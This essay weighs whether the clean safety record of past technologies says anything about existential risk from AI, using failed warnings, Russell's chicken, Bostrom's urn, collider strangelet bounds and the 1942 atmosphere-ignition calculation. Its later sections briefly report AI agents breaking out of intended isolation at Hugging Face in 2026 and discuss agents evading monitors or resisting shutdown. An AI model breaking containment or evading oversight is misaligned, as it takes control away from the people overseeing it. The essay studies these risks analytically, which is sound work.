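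People who cite failed warnings might mean that most technologies don't go wrong, which would be the outcome argument. But Alexander noted that people argue in the same way from failed fears of overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. They might instead mean that prophecies of doom always fail. But nobody had said that coffee would end the world, and some disasters do kill millions, such as the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. One reader suggested the reply that nobody had predicted those disasters far enough ahead. That is a fair answer if the question is whether to trust people who make long-range predictions, rather than whether disasters happen.

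The coffee story could also be a lesson in humility. People were wrong about coffee, so people who worry about AI could be wrong too. This is true, but it should trouble only those who are completely certain. Alexander realised that he had once liked an argument of the same form on the other side of the AI debate. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford's mistake does not show that superintelligent AI is possible, just as a mistake about coffee does not show that AI is safe.

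Alexander also considered whether coffee could be one small piece of evidence among many. That depends on how the person found the example. If they went looking for a failed panic, finding one adds no evidence, because everybody already knew there had been at least one. If they had drawn it at random from all past warnings, it would be weak evidence. By the rule of succession, somebody who knew nothing else about warnings and drew one false alarm would give the next warning a 1 in 3 chance of being right. But people know about far more than one warning, so one more random case should hardly change their view.

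In the strongest version of the argument, coffee is a reminder of all the other panics that proved unfounded. This could be a sound argument, because if a high enough proportion of similar warnings were false alarms, that would be a reason to doubt a new one. But its defenders would need to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. Alexander thought nobody had shown this and that it might be impossible to show. The 88 cases are a partial attempt at such a count, and they give the argument little support.

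He added that even the panic over coffee had some basis. Kings had feared that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and people did organise in them before the English revolution of 1688 and the French one a century later.

### Warnings of harm and warnings of extinction

Socrates worried that writing would weaken memory, the Church that printing would weaken its authority, and railway passengers that they would be unable to breathe at high speed. None of them expected humanity to die out. If most warnings like these were wrong, that is more relevant to claims that AI will make people lazy or spread misinformation than to claims that it will kill everyone.

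*Memetic Judo #1* discusses the narrower argument that predictions of human extinction have never been correct. This is true, but partly because nobody would have survived to observe a correct one. This selection effect causes the anthropic shadow.

If survival does count as evidence, the failed predictions are worth something. Suppose there have been 20 independent warnings of extinction, each with a date that has now passed. The chance that all 20 would fail depends on how reliable such warnings are:

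| Chance that each warning was right | Chance that all 20 fail |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million |
| 10% | 12% |
| 1% | 82% |

Twenty failed warnings give little reason to reject a forecast of a 1% chance of catastrophe, although they are a very good reason to ignore someone who is certain of the date.

The essay also points out that most predictions of doomsday have been religious, and that few have had the support of many relevant experts. It names four that did: the fear that population would outgrow the food supply, the hole in the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war. It treats the first as false and the other three as real dangers that people have averted, at least so far. It is reasonable to consider expert warnings separately, but this list is weak evidence because it was compiled from memory and most of the four warnings were of terrible harm rather than extinction.

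At least one past warning about a technology concerned the end of life on Earth. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, showed they were right. They based their conclusion on how nuclei react with one another, not on the failure of earlier warnings.

### Who gave the warning?

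Teller was helping to design the bomb he was worried about, whereas most of the people in the Pessimists Archive were outraged journalists, according to Daily Maverick. Opponents of coffee included kings who feared being overthrown and alcohol sellers who feared losing business. By contrast, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known people to warn about AI, shared computing's highest award with LeCun for work that modern AI depends on.

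The warning is also older than the technology. Tegmark told The Hub that Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, wrote in 1951 that machines would most likely take control from us gradually. This weakens LeCun's reply to Bengio. The harmless computers of the 1970s did not disprove a warning about machines that surpass people, because they did not surpass people.

People who build a technology usually understand it better than outsiders, but they often have money or careers at stake. In a survey of AI risk scepticism, Yampolskiy (2021) argues that these interests give AI developers a reason to play down the danger, much as tobacco companies spent years assuring the public that cigarettes were safe. By that reasoning, a developer's warning is stronger evidence than a developer's reassurance, because it goes against the developer's interests. Hinton, for example, left Google in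 May 2023 so he could speak freely about the risks of AI.

Andreessen suspects that builders who warn about AI do so to advertise how important their work is. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's regrets over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." He advises people to watch what the builders do, and many of those who warn about AI do keep building it. He also says that people whose job is to study the dangers of AI are paid to find them, and that companies may welcome regulation that protects them from competitors. But AI is central to many of the start-ups Andreessen himself invests in, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, so if motives are a reason to discount the warnings, they are also a reason to discount some of the reassurance.

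Developers of new technologies have both overestimated and underestimated the dangers. Paul Berg and his colleagues, who helped pioneer recombinant DNA, called for precautions that now look stricter than necessary. In 2009 a panel of AI experts doubted that computers would start designing ever more intelligent computers, or that people would lose control of them on a large scale. Yampolskiy, who describes the panel, argues that skill in building AI does not make somebody an expert on its safety, just as an expert on cement may not know where to put a building's emergency exits. He uses this argument to discount developers who are unworried, but it applies equally to those who are alarmed.

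Builders also disagree with one another. LeCun told The Hub that systems like ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe", but doubted that making them larger would produce human-level intelligence. He expected better-controlled designs to replace them within five years. He rejected Hinton's concern that a more intelligent system would come to dominate people, arguing that the desire to dominate comes from evolution and that engineers need not build it in. Both men helped invent the methods behind today's AI, but neither has built the kind of machine they disagree about.

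## When can reasons for thinking a technology different outweigh the record?

A record of past outcomes supports a prediction about a new technology only if the causes of those outcomes will still operate in the new case. To judge whether they will, people need some idea of why the earlier cases turned out as they did. Hinton and LeCun know the same history but disagree about whether it applies to a machine that nobody has built.

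### Russell's chicken

In *On Induction* (1912), the philosopher Bertrand Russell describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and finally wrings its neck. After 1,000 mornings of feeding, the rule of succession would put the chance of no breakfast the next morning at 1 in 1,002, lower than on any earlier morning.

The example shows that a perfect record can end without warning, and that whatever produced the record can also end it. The man was presumably feeding the chicken in order to eat it.

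The farmer eventually kills Russell's chicken, but that doesn't prove that the chicken reasoned badly when it expected to be fed. A pet cat with the same evidence also expects to be fed, and is right. Russell thought that the more often two things have occurred together, and never apart, the more probable it is that they will do so again, although nobody can prove this from experience without assuming it. He also held that a probability is always relative to some data. Somebody who has seen many swans, all of them white, can reasonably conclude that all swans are probably white, even though black swans exist. If she also knows that colour varies a lot within many species, she should be less confident. To have a similar reason for doubt, the chicken would have needed to know why farmers keep chickens.

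So anyone who cites the chicken to argue against relying on the clean record still has to supply the equivalent knowledge about AI. Without it, the example gives just as much reason to doubt that the next bicycle will be safe.

Theory can supply such knowledge, as Laplace saw with the sunrise. Russell adds that the laws of motion also rest on experience, but on far more of it, because the sunrise is only one of countless cases that fit them. We can also use them to work out what could prevent the next sunrise, such as a collision with a very large body, and astronomers can look for one.

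### Bostrom's urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do some harm or are mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. Humanity hasn't drawn a black one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck ("We have just been lucky") rather than wisdom.

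Suppose people have drawn 1,000 balls (an invented figure) from the urn and none was black. The chance of that would be about 0.004% if 1 in 100 balls were black, and about 90% if 1 in 10,000 were. The record therefore practically rules out an urn with many black balls, but it is little evidence against an urn with a few. If 1 in 10,000 were black, the next 1,000 draws would have about a 10% chance of including a black ball.

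Bostrom considers it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that there is none. His remark about luck implies that there is one, because a civilisation whose urn has no black balls doesn't need luck. His hypothesis also covers catastrophes that aren't existential, since its threshold is the death of 15% of humanity or a halving of world output for more than a decade.

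Bostrom's evidence for luck comes from nuclear weapons. When Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard it would be to make a bomb. It turned out, through no one's precautions, to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that a bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Millions of people could then have destroyed a city, some of them would have wanted to, and no government could have confiscated all the glass.

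A defender of the record has a fairly good answer to this example. If an electric current through a bit of metal could release nuclear energy, lightning would probably have done it long ago. Simple arrangements of matter have been forming naturally for billions of years, so there are unlikely to be undiscovered ones that destroy everything around them. But this answer applies only to arrangements that have occurred in nature.

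The image of drawing balls also misrepresents invention, because people don't invent at random and can often tell something about a technology before they develop it. Later technologies may also be unlike earlier ones, which would violate Yudkowsky's condition that a new case should differ from the old ones no more than the old ones differ from each other.

### When nature has already run the experiment

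Particle colliders come much closer to meeting that condition. In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people feared that it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of "strange matter". A negatively charged strangelet that lasted long enough could attract ordinary nuclei and grow until it had converted the whole Earth into strange matter.

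Physicists had theoretical reasons to think a collider could not make dangerous strangelets, but they also had a record. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years, many of them with more energy than any collider can supply. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would probably no longer exist. The physicists were inferring from past safety, as in the outcome argument, but they had a theory of which past events resembled the new one and roughly how many there had been.

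Even so, the match isn't exact. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that anything a cosmic ray knocks out of the Moon moves off at high speed and may not have time to react. The beams in a collider meet head-on, so their debris can be much slower. One group of physicists therefore considered collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any strangelets produced there, and newly forming stars would absorb them. The group used the rate at which astronomers see stars explode to calculate that ten years of running the collider carried a risk of less than 1 in 50 million.

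Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected to how people used such figures. They are upper bounds, and the true risk may well be zero, but anyone who relies on the bound alone has to be willing to accept a risk that high. With 6 billion people alive, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths, and Kent thought it clear that no government would have authorised the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people. A second group's bound, based on the Moon, was 1 in 100,000 on its most cautious assumptions, or 60,000 expected deaths.

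He also compared the bounds with British rules on nuclear waste, under which a risk above one in a million a year of killing about five people was unacceptable. A consistent limit on the risk of killing everyone would be about 1 in $10^{15}$ a year, even ignoring future generations. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. It would be absurd as a forecast of deaths, but it seems a fair way to test whether the bound is reassuring by itself.

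Another of Kent's points applies to any clean record. On the second group's most cautious assumptions, a collider risk of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to one expected disaster on the Moon during its lifetime. If the expected number is $\lambda$, the chance of no disaster is $e^{-\lambda}$, which gives:

| Risk from ten years of the collider | Disasters expected on the Moon so far | Chance that the Moon survives |
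|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 90% |

The Moon's survival is overwhelming evidence against a large risk but almost no evidence against a small one. The second group at first described a bound of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. If the collider were nearly certain to destroy the Earth, the Moon's chance of surviving would be astronomically small. Kent later guessed that the physicists may have assumed it would stay small for lesser risks. But the chance of survival depends exponentially on the risk, so it is close to 1 when the risk is small enough.

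The first group made a similar mistake when it wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million runs of ten years. If each run had a 1 in 50 million chance of destroying the planet, there would be a 63% chance of destroying it at some point during that time.

Kent did not question the theoretical case against strangelets, which he thought physicists generally found convincing. But the bounds also depend on theory about how strangelets would form, how fast they would move and how stable they would be. Someone who doubts the theory of strange matter therefore can't rely on the Moon's survival alone.

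### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Ord and colleagues generalised this worry. A safety report gives the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. If $r$ is the reported risk, $f$ is the chance that the reasoning has a serious flaw, and $s$ is the risk of catastrophe if it does, the overall risk is

$$(1-f)\,r + f\,s$$

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw. If the chance of catastrophe given such a flaw is also 1 in 1,000, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

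A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in an argument is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. In hospitals, about 1–2% of drug doses are wrong, even though staff try hard to calculate them correctly. The first group's argument about the collider had around 30 steps, and if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one.

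Ord and colleagues also cite an actual gap in the argument. The collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case had ignored observer selection. (If Thomas is right that survival is ordinary evidence, the omission did no harm.)

Independent arguments reduce the problem, because all of them would have to fail together. When critics worried that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN might make black holes, physicists replied that several theories predict such holes would evaporate at once. They added that a hole that did not evaporate would probably keep an electric charge. In that case, cosmic rays would already have made similar holes that stopped inside the Earth and, if dangerous, would have destroyed it. Even if both arguments failed, holes that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that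 astronomers can see. Ord and colleagues admired this structure but did not think it settled the matter, since nobody had estimated the chance of disaster if the arguments were wrong.

That last number is also the weak point of their method. If there is always some chance of a mistake, one might fear that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it. The mere possibility of error therefore isn't enough to justify avoiding a technology; people also need some idea of how it could cause harm.

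The formula can be used on the clean record as well. Suppose someone infers from the history of computing that AI carries a 0.1% risk. She thinks there is a 10% chance that AI differs from earlier computing in a way that makes the record irrelevant, and that in that case the risk is 20%. Her overall estimate should be

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 20\% \approx 2.1\%$$

Nearly all of this comes from the second term, so a longer record would hardly change it. The correction also lowers pessimistic estimates. If an argument implies a 99% chance of catastrophe but has a 30% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were flawed, the estimate falls to about 70%.

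### The atmosphere in 1942

Sometimes the record contains no relevant cases. In 1942 Teller worried that an atomic bomb would heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse, releasing enough energy to fuse nearby nuclei, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Lightning and volcanoes had heated the air for billions of years without causing this, but nothing had ever heated it to such a temperature.

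The physicists had to calculate whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. In Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe recalls working on the problem and finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller published a fuller analysis in a 1946 report. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the report found that the air would always lose energy to radiation faster than the reactions could supply it. Where the three physicists were unsure, they deliberately overestimated the danger, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react very readily.

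They didn't claim complete certainty. The margin of safety shrank as the temperature rose, and they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental basis. Later work supported them. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as the water contains.

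In this case theory provided an answer but no probability. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said that he would have stopped the work if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent found no basis for such a number in the analysis. When Kent enquired in 2000, Bethe thought the number much too high and suggested that Compton had made it up.

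Physicists at the same laboratory got a different calculation badly wrong. They expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb of 1954 to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the explosion, but the other added to it too. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. Bostrom remarks that we may be lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not the other one.

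That is a fair warning about trusting experts, but the atmospheric calculation was less vulnerable to an overlooked reaction. The bomb's designers were trying to predict its actual yield, so leaving out a reaction gave them the wrong answer. The work on the atmosphere used pessimistic assumptions, and an overlooked reaction would have had to outweigh them to change the conclusion. The physicists were also lucky that the problem involved a few kinds of particle and forces they already understood well. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system much more capable than people would behave.

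### What might make AI different

People who consider the record a poor guide to AI usually point to three differences from earlier technologies: AI systems can pursue goals, may come to exceed human ability at almost everything, and may help to build their successors. Bridges and payroll programs can fail, but they don't try to evade inspection or build better versions of themselves.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) reduces the argument that AI endangers humanity to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, which could happen in four ways. The science might prove too hard, or people might ban the research. If very powerful systems do arrive, their goals might keep them from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

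The computers of the last 80 years never became powerful enough to threaten humanity by themselves, so their harmlessness is very weak evidence about the second premise. The record gives some reason to doubt the first premise, since many predictions about computers came true late or not at all.

Cappelen and colleagues think that people who dismiss the risk should have to explain which of the four stories they are relying on. They estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each chance is 50%, the risk is 1 in 16, or about 6%. To get the risk below 1%, each story would need a more than 68% chance of holding. They conclude that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out any significant risk. It is hard to say whether 68% is unreasonable, and an optimist with one very strong story doesn't need the other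 three to be strong.

The evidence about what AI can do has changed quickly. AI succeeded at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) then reported that AI had beaten champion debaters at persuasion and was nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A system can have these particular skills and still fail at ordinary work.

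AI is already helping to build its successors, but people still do much of the work that requires judgement. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing over 80% of the code it merged into its software. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though people supervise that work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In an independent test reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

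The evidence on goals is harder to interpret. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were pursuing a goal their makers had not intended, but it seems to have been a narrow one related to their test.

### The reply that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor gave the best-known reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal", but they expect it to change the world about as much as electricity did. They think this will take decades, because people have to find uses for a new method and then reorganise their work around it. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because their layouts had to be redesigned. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which gives people time to notice problems.

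They also distinguish what a system can do from how much power it has. A very capable system has little power if nobody connects it to anything important. They therefore don't think safety depends on giving AI the right goals. People can audit and monitor systems, restrict their access and build in ways to shut them down, as they do with other machines and with one another. On this view, the record is relevant to AI because people kept control of earlier technologies by such means.

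Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people in two of the areas that cause most concern, forecasting political events and persuading others to act against their own interests. The results on debating and donations count somewhat against the second prediction but don't refute it, since giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests. The break-ins count more directly against their confidence that AI can be controlled, because the agents were supposed to be isolated. They could answer that the isolation was badly built and that engineers know how to do better.

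In November 2025 they published a list of points on which they agreed with Kokotajlo and some of his co-authors on *AI 2027*. Both sides accepted that AI would behave like a normal technology until systems could do more or less everything people can, and that such systems would not be a normal technology if they arrived in the next few years. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether and how soon they will arrive. The agreement is a considerable concession for anyone relying on the clean record, because it means the record covers AI only up to a certain level of ability.

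### Could any observation count against the difference?

In 2026 one critic complained that people use the phrase "AI is different" to dismiss every comparison with the past. If someone points out that rulers controlled coerced populations for millennia, the reply is that a superintelligent AI would be more capable and more alien than any human population. If the objection is that neither humans nor chimpanzees single-mindedly pursue one goal, the reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way to. If it is that firms still hire programmers instead of spending the money on computing power, the reply is that a sufficiently advanced system would get around whatever limits AI now. The critic argued that because the feared system is always in the future and never fully specified, people can claim it differs in whatever way suits their argument, and no fact about present systems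 can refute them.

Some people do argue like this, and they should be able to name an observation that would make them less worried. The critic adds that economists still disagree about how much the internet has contributed to output, despite having the data, so predictions about an unprecedented machine should be even less reliable. But that is a reason to distrust all confident forecasts about advanced AI, including those that say it will be safe.

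The complaint is also too strong, because the mechanisms can be partly tested. The critic wrote that current systems showed no self-improvement. If AI's share of AI research had stayed below 1% for years while the systems got better at everything else, that would have been evidence against a rapid takeoff. The share rose instead, if Anthropic's figures are right. If progress in AI research doesn't speed up as a result, the worriers should lower their estimates. Researchers can also test whether agents obey an instruction to stop when it conflicts with their task, or measure how often agents evade a monitor.

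Such tests cannot cover the last step, from a system that people can still study safely to one that they can't. This may be why Rosenberg and colleagues expected their two groups to still disagree widely even after learning whether AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. People who think AI is a normal technology face the same difficulty, since they can describe each new ability as one more tool until AI gains an ability that doesn't fit that description.

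### How far should an estimate move?

The insurer's method of multiplying the prior odds by a likelihood ratio shows what a claimed difference would have to achieve. Suppose the record justifies a prior of 1%, and the evidence that AI is different is 20 times as probable if AI will cause an existential catastrophe as if it won't. Then

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 20 = \frac{20}{99}$$

which is a probability of 17%. A record that looked reassuring has left a risk close to that of a roll of a die.

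It is difficult to justify a ratio of 20, though. Much of the evidence consists of a convincing story about how AI could escape control, and people can tell convincing stories about safe technologies too. Suppose such stories exist for 90% of dangerous technologies and 30% of safe ones. The likelihood ratio is then only 3, and the 1% prior rises to about 3%. The result depends heavily on the prior:

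| Prior | After a ratio of 3 | After a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% |
| 1% | 3% | 17% |
| 10% | 25% | 69% |

The three differences probably aren't independent. A system that surpasses people at almost everything would also be good at AI research, so the second difference already implies much of the third. Giving each difference a ratio of 3 and multiplying them to get 27, which would raise 1% to 21%, would be right only if the differences were independent both among dangerous technologies and among safe ones.

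A better way to reach a high likelihood ratio is to find evidence that safe technologies seldom produce. People tell frightening stories about many safe technologies, but few of those stories should survive a determined attempt to refute them. If 80% of the stories about dangerous technologies survived and only 4% of those about safe ones did, the ratio would be 20. The story that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere failed as soon as Bethe did the calculation. The story of an AI catastrophe has survived years of argument, but nobody has been able to test it as severely, so the argument alone gives a ratio well below 20.
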